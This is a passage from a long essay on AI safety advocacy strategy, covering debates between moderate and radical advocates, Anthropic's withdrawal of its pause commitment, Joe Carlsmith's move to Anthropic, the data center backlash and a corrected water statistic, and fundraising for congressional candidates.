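Shlegeris's evidence is mostly his impression of his own work, compared with his impression of radicals from a distance. He seems to overstate one contrast when he writes that radicals don't get to see whether people act on their requests. ControlAI asks each lawmaker for a signature and counts the results. A signature is a small act, though, and lawmakers can't correct ControlAI's García Martínez about how AI works the way an engineer can correct Shlegeris.

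Several commenters thought the informed audience was part of the problem. One pointed out that company staff correct a moderate according to their own worldview. The engineer will catch the mistake about the monitor, but she is less likely to question whether the company should be building the system at all. After enough of these conversations, the moderate may stop questioning it too. Another thought friendship has a similar effect, because it is hard to believe that people you like are doing harm. When someone replied that moderates mostly deal with safety researchers, who generally aren't doing harm, the commenter agreed that this made the problem less worrying.

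Another objection was that moderates get better feedback because they ask easier questions. Finding a cheap safeguard is much easier than finding a way to change how the whole world develops AI. Physicists have even better-informed critics, but nobody would recommend physics as a way to decide how to govern AI. A defender of the essay first replied that moderates and radicals study much the same questions, then withdrew about half of that claim.

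Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, added that big changes inside companies depend much more on coalitions than on technical knowledge. If so, the technical skill that Shlegeris's audience rewards matters most for small decisions. A person used to technical arguments may also dismiss a warning about extinction because one detail is shaky, even if the conclusion doesn't depend on that detail.

### Whether moderates believe what sounds moderate

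Yudkowsky answered Shlegeris by citing two reports from Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra's report used comparisons with the human brain and other biological quantities to estimate when people could afford to train transformative AI, with a median of about 2050. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report estimated a 5 percent risk of catastrophe from AI that seeks power. Yudkowsky thought both looked absurd in hindsight, and said that "extremists" had said so at the time. He described moderates as people selected for believing things that sound reasonable at a social gathering, and argued that the world has no tendency to be reasonable in that way. He added that people who enjoy being extreme go wrong just as quickly.

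Yudkowsky got two facts wrong. He dated Cotra's report to 2021 instead of 2020, and he said Carlsmith had put only an 80 percent chance on anyone even trying to build AI that acts as an agent. Carlsmith's figure was for a narrower claim, that there would be strong incentives to build systems that outperform the best people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand what it means to hold power over humans. Yudkowsky accepted both corrections. The person who corrected him about Carlsmith still agreed that the report was wrong in an important way. Carlsmith had multiplied the probabilities of several steps, which makes the overall probability too low if AI could also take over by a route that skips one of them.

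Shlegeris complained that Yudkowsky was mocking other people's clear predictions without having made any. Someone in the same thread then quoted Yudkowsky's 2021 reply to Cotra, in which he reluctantly acknowledged that his behavior implied a median "well before 2050", which is a prediction, though a vague one. Another commenter noted that Cotra had given about a 25 percent chance by 2040. If Yudkowsky's median was 2040, they differed by only 25 percentage points about that year, a modest gap on such an uncertain question. The AI 2027 forecasters' medians of 2030 and 2035 suggest that Yudkowsky was wrong, but in a better direction than Cotra.

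One commenter distinguished moderate beliefs from moderate strategies. He said that many of his own political opinions are outside the mainstream, but he votes for whichever ordinary candidate seems less bad. Yudkowsky had attacked moderate beliefs, whereas Shlegeris had praised a moderate strategy. Shlegeris also argued that hardly anyone was yet pressing AI companies for specific safety measures in 2020, so the two reports couldn't show how such work affects people.

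That answers the examples well, but the strategy may still affect what the people using it believe. Someone who needs a company to keep inviting her has a reason to sound reasonable to its staff. She may end up believing what she says, like the debaters who came to believe the side they had drawn by lot. Two reports picked by a critic can't show how often this happens, and neither can Shlegeris's confidence that he has avoided it.

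### Who gets to hear the criticism

A commenter suggested that radicals can speak freely about AI companies while moderates have relationships to protect. Shlegeris agreed, but thought this mattered more for the group's beliefs than for his own. He says harsh things in private, sometimes to quite large groups, and finds he can get away with saying fairly harsh things in public. His essay, for example, describes AI companies as lumbering toward the destruction of the world through "ignorance, greed, and contemptible personal ambition".

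He concedes a lot by distinguishing the group from the individual. A moderate who tells thirty colleagues that a company's safety plan is hopeless has kept her own thinking honest and helped theirs, but a legislator who knows only her polite public comments will assume that an expert has looked at the plan and found it acceptable. Private criticism also goes uncorrected by outsiders. Shlegeris counted it as an advantage that he doesn't have to worry about how strangers will read his remarks, but a commenter pointed out that some of those strangers might have shown him he was wrong.

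Whether holding back criticism is worthwhile depends on how much influence it preserves. When asked for examples of success, Shlegeris named AI companies' research on AI control (safeguards designed to work even if an AI system tries to get around them) and pointed to Google DeepMind's safety plan. A skeptic thought the idea was so obvious that companies would have pursued it anyway. Shlegeris answered that working out the details and pushing for them had made a big difference to companies' plans. He is well placed to know, but he is judging his own work, and outsiders can't see the conversations his claim is based on.

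### Vouching for a promise to pause

People with friends at a company often assure others that it can be trusted. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, introduced in September 2023, shows what can happen to such an assurance. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, summarizes the central commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was a little softer. It said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind.

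Supporters welcomed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The forum post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) opened by cheering Anthropic for "making good commitments". In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Paul Christiano wrote that voluntary action wasn't enough, but he expected such policies to make regulation easier by giving governments existing practices to build on. One critic recalled on LessWrong that in almost every discussion he had with Anthropic's staff, they called the policy an explicit commitment and told him to hold the company to it.

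Well before the policy changed, a reviewer of the 2023 post wrote that Anthropic had presented it misleadingly, at least to the AI safety community. The reviewer said the text didn't strictly require a pause, and they didn't expect Anthropic to pause in practice.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the commitment. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the safety measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations, but promises to stay in line with them if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The policy also requires Anthropic to publish safety goals, grade its own progress, and report on its models' risks every three to six months, with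 outside review in some cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. First, tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For instance, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some safeguards for the most capable models, such as security against the best-equipped state hackers, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The policy adds that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace of development.

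The argument about one company pausing alone is serious, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it already had competitors. The company says it had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards became necessary. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. A promise to pause is most useful when competition puts a company that pauses at a disadvantage, so competition is a poor excuse for dropping the promise.

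Anthropic deserves some credit for how it made the change. It said that the situation it feared, pausing alone while others raced ahead, had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before having to break it. It considered keeping the promise on paper by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. The public is better informed when a company openly withdraws a commitment than when it keeps the wording and quietly makes it meaningless.

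Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), speaking for himself. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He acknowledged that people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself to the policy. The critic who remembered the conversations with staff said that Karnofsky had always been clear about this. Another replied that Karnofsky had written a report called *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a title that didn't suggest the commitments were optional.

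*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would feel betrayed if he had ever believed in the policy. He asked people to notice how often his cynicism turned out to be right. One reader was willing to give him credit but wanted to see where he had called the policy empty in advance. That is a fair request, and the skeptical reviewer could meet it because they had put their doubt in writing.

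The staff who called the policy a firm commitment were probably sincere, but their listeners came to believe, wrongly, that the company had given up its freedom to change the policy. An official who decided in 2023 that a law requiring pauses was unnecessary, because Anthropic had already promised to pause, would have been relying on a promise that lasted 29 months. Staff could have accurately said, "This is the current policy, and the company can change it."

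Christiano's forecast has held up better than the promise. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and that the ideas helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. As Anthropic describes them, those laws require companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. They make part of the voluntary policy mandatory, but not the part about pausing. Anthropic had issued three further versions of its policy by the end of May 2026.

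### Joe Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, whose 5 percent estimate Yudkowsky had mocked, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also wrote that Anthropic might play an important part in human extinction, that no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let any company try.

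He joined Anthropic because he thought it might be the best way he could help. The company wanted him to work on the document that describes how Claude, its AI model, should think and behave, and he believed his training in philosophy suited the job. He had written about AI development from a distance for years and wanted to see it up close. He judged that Anthropic was probably doing more good than harm, because a leading company can study dangerous behavior in its own models, share the evidence and support regulation. But he was wary of any argument that relied on Anthropic doing such things even if they crippled its business.

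Elmore called Carlsmith a sellout. In an interview with Liron Shapira, *Holly Elmore exposes AI doom enablers*, she said that nobody who takes a job at Anthropic can claim to be serious about safety. A commenter on *Influence from within on AI doesn't work, so bye bye* said she was calling out everyone, employee or not, who puts the chance of disaster in double digits and stays friendly with the people building the technology. Another critic thought Carlsmith's post read like a full justification for refusing the job but reached the opposite conclusion. A reader answered that Carlsmith found the counterarguments stronger than the critic did.

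Elmore is right that Carlsmith's presence at Anthropic sends a message, because people who hear that a well-known writer on AI risk has joined the company may infer that it is safe. Carlsmith knew this, and wrote the post partly to show how limited his endorsement was. The post is unusually frank, but it is also very long, and many more people will learn that he took the job than will read his reservations.

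He had also negotiated what he could say. Anthropic must approve his public writing about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI risk, as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He agreed to keep its communications staff informally updated on what he planned to write. He recognized that informal pressure might still restrain him, and said that if it did, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. But he didn't consider it his duty to speak up every time he disagreed with the company.

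Other people have had less freedom because Anthropic used to have secret non-disparagement agreements. People who signed them promised not to criticize the company and couldn't reveal the promise. Carlsmith called this bad and thought one of the company's founders had described it misleadingly. The founder later clarified the description. Anthropic has stopped using the agreements and no longer enforces the old ones. While they were in force, outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee who didn't criticize the company was content or had promised to stay silent.

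Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the post argued mostly about money. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and one commenter asked why someone who might have to judge whether a model was safe would accept a stake in its success. Carlsmith agreed that this was a real conflict of interest. He wanted the money partly to give away and partly for his own security and family, so he planned to accept the shares for now and keep reconsidering.

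Another Anthropic employee said he had never noticed his shares affecting what he argued for inside the company. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted this, but thought other pressures on him were much stronger: his friends, a secure job with high status, the pleasure of having inside knowledge, and reluctance to hurt anyone's feelings. All but the job apply to an outside adviser too, so refusing a salary from an AI company doesn't fully protect anyone's judgment.

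Carlsmith's post discussed earlier changes to Anthropic's scaling policy and warned that relying on such policies has limits, especially as competition increases, because companies can revise them. The warning looked well founded less than four months later, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Carlsmith had also written that Anthropic might one day have to leave the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. Readers asked what conditions would call for that, since his post named none.

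### Whether insiders lose influence by speaking out

People who hold back criticism of a company usually assume that it would stop listening to them if they spoke up. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed. Speaking publicly seems to have brought the signers and their managers together, which is some evidence that insiders overestimate the risk of losing influence.

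The letter's friendly reception is weak evidence about how companies treat critics, because people don't hold back statements that their company is willing to endorse. An employee who thinks her own company's safety tests are a sham can learn little from how her bosses received a letter they agreed with. She would also be speaking alone. A company can't easily punish a thousand people, but it can stop inviting one person to meetings without ever explaining why. The list of signatures also leaves out anyone who was afraid to sign or had already quit.

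The *Statement on Superintelligence* is a harder case for employees because it calls for prohibiting what AI companies are trying to build. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Several people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed anyway. Carlsmith hadn't signed when a reader asked him about it. He said he supported the right kind of global prohibition but wanted to think through the condition about public support, so fear isn't the only reason people don't sign. Whether managers were still consulting the employees a year after they signed would be better evidence than the number of names on the July letter.

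## Joining a data center backlash that rests partly on false claims

AI companies train and run their models in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and often need water for cooling. In 2026, opposition to these buildings became a bigger political force in the United States than anything AI safety advocates had organized. The opponents make both accurate and false complaints, so people who fear a catastrophe from AI face the same choice as the advocate in the town with the failing wells. They can repeat, tolerate or correct false claims that turn voters against AI companies.

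### How strong the opposition is

In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center near them, and 48 percent were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Later polls put local opposition between 57 and 75 percent, but they asked different questions, so they can't show a trend. *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (Pew Research Center, 2026) describes surveys that asked the same questions in January and August, when the share of adults who thought data centers were mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30 to 49 percent. By the fall, 58 percent disliked political leaders who support building data centers locally, and 9 percent liked such leaders.

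In the November midterms, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. The article also describes a survey of 1,000 adults in which majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans, opposed data centers in their communities.

Nobody knows exactly how much construction this has stopped. Heatmap, a news outlet that also sells data on local opposition, counted at least $260 billion in canceled projects in the first nine months of 2026, about half of it between July and September. Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) adds that only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned cost. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that the firm Relae counted 16 canceled projects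 worth $64 billion from July to September, about half of Heatmap's figure for that period.

Meanwhile, companies keep building data centers. *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026), an analysis of satellite images by Cleanview, another firm that sells such data, found 58 gigawatts of capacity under construction, nearly as much as the 65 gigawatts already operating. New construction fell 28 percent from a record high between spring and summer, then picked up in October.

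### Which complaints are true

Some neighbors have good reason to be angry. Data centers can be noisy, and companies that can't get enough power from the grid often burn gas on site. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (2026) reports that 59 unpermitted gas turbines powering one of Elon Musk's data centers released thousands of tons of pollutants into mostly Black communities in Mississippi.

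The complaint about electricity prices is also sound, though people often exaggerate it. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centers will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29 percent by the end of the decade. Household bills would rise by a smaller percentage, because they also cover power lines and other costs. One respondent to the survey in Talking Points Memo said that local water and electricity prices had more than doubled since a data center arrived. That may be true of one town, but it is far above the projected range, and the increases could have had other causes.

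Many of the false claims are about water. A data center can strain a small local water system. Tom's Hardware describes one that used 29 million gallons over 15 months before neighbors noticed low water pressure. That is about 64,000 gallons a day, or roughly what 200 American households use. But a chatbot question uses far less than the bottle of water many people believe it does. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini model uses 0.26 milliliters, so a half-liter bottle would cover about 1,900 prompts. Google has an interest in a low number, and its estimate leaves out the water that power stations use, but neither comes close to explaining such a large gap.

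Other claims mislead without being false. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental effects, points to a famous headline that linked dry taps to a data center's water use. The article was about the center's construction, not the water it used once it was running, so a hurried reader would come away with the wrong cause.

### A water figure a thousand times too large

The best-documented error is in *Empire of AI* (2025), Karen Hao's critical history of OpenAI. Hao wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, in greater Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents.

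Google's plans allowed the center to draw 169 liters of drinking water per second, or about 5.3 billion liters a year. If that were a thousand times what the residents used, they would use 5.3 million liters a year in total, or about 60 liters each. That is less than a cup a day per person for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing the toilet.

The figure for the residents' consumption was in cubic meters, but Hao's comparison treated it as liters, which made it 1,000 times too small. With the right unit, each resident uses about 166 liters a day, which is normal for a city, and the data center's maximum draw is about equal to the residents' total use.

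Masley, who found the mistake in late 2025, said Hao was off by a factor of 4,500. The confusion of units accounts for a factor of 1,000, which anyone can check with a calculator. The remaining factor of 4.5 comes from Masley's assumption that the center would usually draw about 22 percent of what the residents use, much less than its permitted maximum. That assumption is reasonable, but it is an estimate for a center that Google never built as planned.

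Hao publicly acknowledged the error and thanked Masley. Her correction also shows that she could have made much the same argument without the false number. Residents had reason to object because central Chile had been in drought for more than a decade and a foreign company wanted the right to take as much drinking water as everyone in Cerrillos used.

Hao and the readers who repeated her figure made an honest mistake, but a campaigner who still uses it after seeing the correction is lying.

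### The case for joining

AI safety advocates have rarely had as many people on their side as they do in the data center backlash. The Stop the AI Race protest in March drew a couple of hundred people at most. Over one weekend in July, opponents of data centers held 142 protests in 42 states, according to Tom's Hardware. Both movements oppose the same companies, and advocates who refuse to work with anyone who has a fact wrong will have few allies on any subject.

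Data centers are also practical to regulate. Officials can't easily see what a company does with its software, but a building that uses as much power as a city is hard to hide. A limit on such buildings is therefore easier to enforce, and could one day be the basis for an international agreement. It could also slow AI research, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. Someone who thinks nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe may therefore want fewer data centers, regardless of how much water the buildings use.

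Senator Bernie Sanders has defended a national halt on similar grounds. When he announced that he would introduce a moratorium on new data centers, he said opponents had called him a Luddite and pro-Chinese for it. His reason was that AI is "the most profound technological revolution in world history" and would have enormous effects on jobs and much else, though he could have begun with water, which would have been easier to explain.

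Supporters of an alliance can also argue that opponents' stated complaints aren't their real ones. One reader of an earlier post by Masley suggested that complaints about a site are what people "reach for when they try to express the underlying feeling of powerlessness". Others mentioned the secrecy agreements that developers ask landowners and officials to sign, which make people distrust everything else they hear about a project. If these readers are right, correcting the water figure wouldn't change what opponents want, and an advocate who joins them isn't exploiting a misunderstanding.

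The evidence for this is mixed. Pew found that people who live near a data center and people who don't have similar views of them, so most opposition can't come from direct experience of noise or low water pressure. But in a survey described in Talking Points Memo, where people gave reasons in their own words, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent quality of life and 10 percent utility costs. Only 13 percent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. One person in that group wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", as an AI safety advocate might.

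Another poll is weaker evidence for the importance of the water claims than it first seemed. Masley had cited it as finding that support for data centers swings by 31 points when people learn that the centers can recycle water. A reader found that 37 percent of respondents had said this made them more supportive and 6 percent less supportive, which doesn't mean that 31 percent changed sides. Other arguments got similar results, including the odd one that AI can fight inflation, so respondents may just have been agreeable. Masley thanked the reader and said he would edit the post.

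People don't always know their own motives, so the low figure for distrust of AI may be an underestimate. But advocates have a reason to want this to be true, because it would let them count anyone who complains about data center noise as a supporter of their cause.

### Masley's case against

Masley worries about advanced AI himself, so people ask him why he doesn't go along with claims that hurt the industry. He answered in a 2026 post, which he called more speculative than his usual writing. He thinks the backlash is between neutral and somewhat negative for AI safety, but says he could be drastically wrong.

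Masley was running Effective Altruism DC, a city group, when he found Hao's error. Effective altruism's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from a co-founder of Facebook, whose parent company is one of the biggest builders of data centers. The post doesn't say who pays for Masley's work. These ties are a reason to check his numbers, but his correction of Hao holds up. He raises another possible bias himself, which is that he may want his views on data centers to fit with his views on AI safety.

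His first objection is that most opponents dislike the buildings, not AI, so their anger won't naturally turn into support for AI safety. The survey answers mostly support him. This also makes the alliance fragile, because companies can fix many of the complaints. If they recycle their water, muffle their fans and pay for their own power plants, a voter who cares only about those things will have no reason to object, and the companies can go on building the same AI.

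Masley also thinks the false claims lead people to believe that AI is useless. Someone who believes that each prompt wastes a bottle of water will find it hard to believe that AI is powerful. She may refuse to try a chatbot, and so never see how fast the models improve, which he considers the easiest argument for taking the danger seriously. His account is plausible, but his only evidence is his own experience of meeting people like this when he started writing on the subject, and plenty of people think that AI is both wasteful and dangerous.

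Masley also fears that voters will treat a ban on data centers as the tough position on AI and regulation of the models as the soft one. A politician who has backed a moratorium can then say she has dealt with AI, though a pause in construction does nothing to test a model for dangerous abilities. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* describes New York's order, the first statewide pause, which stops environmental permits for up to a year for centers that use at least 50 megawatts. New York has also passed a law on catastrophic risk from AI models, so a state can do both. But it passed that law before the pause, and Masley fears what happens when the pause comes first. The researchers in Talking Points Memo expect the opposite, since they think the midterms gave Democrats a reason to regulate AI, and the new Congress will provide some evidence about who is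 right.

He seems to care most about the argument from trust. AI safety advocates ask people to believe that machines might kill everyone, an extraordinary claim that listeners can't check. But listeners can check claims about water. If advocates mislead them about water because the stakes are so high, listeners have good reason to think advocates would do the same about extinction. He adds that bad statistics attract people who don't mind bad statistics, and that having many such people would harm a movement that has to make hard judgments under uncertainty.

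This argument seems to be Masley's strongest, and it doesn't depend on how much a moratorium slows AI. But it is only an objection to making false claims, not to working with people who believe them. Masley says advocates shouldn't shun those people. To his knowledge, no AI safety group spreads the water claims, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to stop correcting them.

He goes further and says that most communities would choose to allow data centers if they knew all the costs and benefits. That is much harder to establish than an error in units. Someone who lives beside unpermitted gas turbines could know every relevant fact and still vote against a data center.

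### How long a ban would delay AI

Masley doubts that local bans slow AI much, because a company that one county turns away usually finds another county that wants it. He says the most dangerous abilities first appear in training runs at perhaps a dozen very large campuses, and he knows of no ban that has affected any of them. Most bans would therefore make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without slowing that training.

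Masley cites Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who estimated that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley doesn't reproduce the calculation, but he says it assumes that nobody would build any of the blocked data centers elsewhere. Companies would build at least some of them elsewhere, so the true delay should be shorter.

*The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis that allow a rough check. New York's pause has delayed nearly 1 gigawatt of capacity, and the American industry may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027. One gigawatt is 2 percent of 50, or about a week's worth of building. For the pause to set progress back by only 5 or 10 hours, only about 3 to 6 percent of the lost building time can turn into lost progress.

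That share is low but possible. Companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and they could slow that service before cutting research. Progress also comes partly from better methods, not just more machines. If companies cut everything equally, a ban like New York's might cause a delay of a few days. The delay could hardly be more than a week, so Narayanan's main point holds even if his number is too small.

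The estimate is less useful for judging the whole movement, because campaigners don't want to stop at one state. According to Cleanview, nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41 percent of the country's planned capacity. If they all paused for a year and no projects moved elsewhere, the delay at Narayanan's rate would be four to nine days. If every lost day of building set AI progress back a full day, the delay would be about five months. The actual delay would probably be much nearer the low end, but it depends almost entirely on how companies would ration their remaining computing power, which nobody outside them knows.

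Local opposition may also have begun to affect the largest sites. Davis and Olson report that Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays at Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus in New Mexico planned for OpenAI. They attribute the delays partly to local opposition and partly to permits and power supply. Delays are less severe than a ban, and OpenAI could train its models elsewhere, but Masley said this kind of case would matter more.

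Masley names one outcome that would prove him wrong, a national moratorium combined with strict export controls to keep China from catching up. That outcome has become somewhat more likely. Planetizen, the city planning site where McLaren writes, reported in late November that some incoming Democratic leaders in the House were urging a national moratorium. But President Trump strongly supports data centers and could veto a moratorium.

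### What an honest ally can do

Suppose a woman who fears human extinction from AI goes to a county hearing about a proposed data center. The speaker before her says the center will use a thousand times as much water as the whole county. She knows this is false, but she also wants the county to reject the center.

If she repeats the figure, she is lying, even if the speaker before her believed it or she thinks the county should reject the center anyway. The same goes for an organization that signs a joint letter containing the figure.

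Her silence is harder to judge. If she sits at the back and says nothing, she hasn't endorsed the figure, because nobody expects each person in a crowded room to correct every earlier speaker. But if the organizers have put her on stage as their AI expert, the audience will take her silence as agreement, and she is misleading them by omission. Either way, she has to tell the truth if someone asks her. Masley says most AI safety groups he knows already do this when asked about water.

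She could also march with the people who make the claim. This needn't deceive anyone, because people in a crowd hold many opinions and a marcher is mainly responsible for her own sign. But she risks her reputation. If a newspaper photographs her beneath a banner about water, an official who knows the banner is wrong may discount what she tells him about AI.

Or she could support the same ban and give her real reason: "I think these companies are building something they don't know how to control, and they need this data center to do it." That is honest even if everyone else supports the ban because of concerns about water. She can add that gas turbines pollute the air, if she believes that and cares about it. But if she talks only about turbines because extinction sounds strange, she is doing what the policy staff in Washington did when they talked only about bioweapons.

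Whichever of these she chooses, she can still challenge the false figure. She can privately show the organizers the arithmetic and suggest that they lead with the noise, the turbines and the power bills. They may resent it, and the campaign may lose some voters who cared only about water. But it would also drop the claim that the company's lawyers could most easily disprove in front of the county board.

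## Raising money for political candidates

Honest testimony at a county hearing may not win the vote, so some people in the AI safety community have tried to help elect candidates they expect to take AI risk seriously. They raised money for Carrick Flynn in 2022 and for Alex Bores in 2025 and 2026. Both ran for Congress as Democrats and lost their primaries, although super PACs spent more than $10 million to help each of them. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend unlimited money on campaign ads but may not coordinate them with a candidate.

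In *A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, Raymond Arnold recalls donating to Flynn while "feeling kinda skeezy about it" and donating to Bores fairly confidently.

### Carrick Flynn

Flynn had worked on AI governance and pandemic preparedness at research institutes. He ran for a new House seat in Oregon and made preventing pandemics a central promise. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who funded biosecurity work at Open Philanthropy and had been Flynn's colleague at Oxford, asked EA Forum readers to donate. In the title of his post, he called his own gift the best $5,800 he had ever donated. That was the legal maximum for one donor, half for the primary and half for the general election. Flynn had never held elected office, so donors had no voting record to judge and had to rely on his expertise and the word of people who knew him.

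Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried. Protect Our Future, a super PAC he financed, spent more than $10 million on Flynn's behalf, an unusually large sum for a House primary. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won the May 2022 primary with about 37 percent of the vote, and Flynn came second with about 18 percent.

### Alex Bores

Bores, a New York State Assembly member and former computer engineer, wrote the RAISE Act, which requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish their safeguards and report safety incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and the governor signed an amended version that December. In October 2025, Bores entered the race for an open House seat in Manhattan. On LessWrong, AI safety researcher Eric Neyman argued for supporting him, citing the RAISE Act and saying that early donations would improve his chances. Arnold gave $7,000, by then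 the legal maximum. The campaign reported raising more than $1 million on its first day.

The AI industry's own super PAC network, Leading the Future, made Bores its top target. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an early attack ad claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. Bores warned that the spending would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI (Newsday, 2026).

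Bores lost on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won 39 percent of the vote. Committees that favor AI regulation spent $19 million supporting Bores, while the industry's Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) later described Bores as "buried by Big Tech's coffers", which is misleading because his allies outspent the industry. A super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million on Lasher, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*, so outside money on the two sides was roughly equal.

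Lasher told both AI companies in his victory speech that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", then pledged to pursue much the same AI regulation as Bores. If he keeps that pledge, Bores's supporters spent $19 million on a choice between two candidates who would vote similarly on AI. They could answer that Bores would have led on the issue, while Lasher may only follow, and that abandoning Bores would have taught other legislators not to cross the industry. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. If so, the signal was mixed, because legislators learned that someone would help them if the industry attacked, but that the help might not be enough.

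### Why Arnold trusted one donation more than the other

Arnold didn't necessarily think anything was wrong with Flynn, but he disliked the case for supporting him, which amounted to saying that it would be good to have an effective altruist in office. Other people may have known more, but Arnold didn't hear much of it. He donated anyway, and admits he wouldn't have defended the choice in public. A community with plenty of money can't keep choosing candidates this way, because anyone can claim to share its beliefs.

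He later described what would count as better evidence. The best candidates have suffered politically for standing by a principle, have no record of manipulating people, or have passed a bill that would help. Candidates who have only promised such a bill publicly rank lower, but the promise still counts because donors can hold them to it. At a minimum, a candidate should make sense in private and have the approval of someone who is good at spotting liars.

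Most of the evidence Flynn's supporters could offer was of the weakest kind, while Bores had passed a law. Arnold thought Bores's record was good enough to justify a $7,000 donation, even though he didn't trust Bores's promoters to have noticed if Bores were a sociopath and accepted that Bores might later betray his principles.

These standards are hard for newcomers to meet, because someone who hasn't held office can't have passed a law. They also don't compare a candidate with his opponent. Bores did well on them, but a donor also needed to know how Lasher would vote.

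### How raising money distorts judgment

Suppose a woman once worked for a candidate and saw him break a promise to a colleague. Her friends are now raising money for him because they think he will vote for AI safety laws. Donors need to know about the broken promise, but she has several reasons not to tell them.

Her friends have vouched for the candidate, so criticizing him would embarrass them. Arnold thinks mutual reputation alliances like this one are especially harmful because their members don't want anyone to keep track of the alliances. A donor who asks around may hear ten endorsements without learning that the endorsers are protecting one another.

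The candidate might also win, and a vindictive congressman can do more harm to a former employee than she can do to him. Arnold notes that people like her often share what they know only if nobody can trace it to them. By the time the warning reaches a donor, it may be only a vague remark that someone had doubts.

Organizers also have legitimate reasons to keep their plans secret. A rival who learns early that a group plans to raise a million dollars for a candidate can prepare attacks or warn off donors. But the same secrecy keeps out people who might have objected.

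Candidates learn which words bring in money. A candidate who notices that donors give after he mentions AI risk will mention it more often, whether or not he has thought about it. Arnold adds that donors want influence for ordinary selfish reasons and easily deceive themselves about this. A person who has just given $7,000 would rather believe that the candidate is sincere.

### Arnold's proposal

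In December 2025, Arnold proposed a political coalition that would guard against these problems. He wanted the people who judge candidates, whom he called watchdogs, to be separate from those who persuade others to donate, because fundraisers need to inspire conviction, which makes it harder for them to stay impartial. The watchdogs would investigate candidates privately while fundraising was still being kept quiet and share their findings with potential donors. Afterward they would publish their assessments so that everyone could see how well they had judged.

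Watchdogs would distinguish what they observed from what they inferred. They would report on each cause separately, so that a donor who cares about AI but not veganism could find what she needed. Some would watch the coalition itself for small compromises that might add up to corruption. This would help only if donors refused to give when the warnings were serious.

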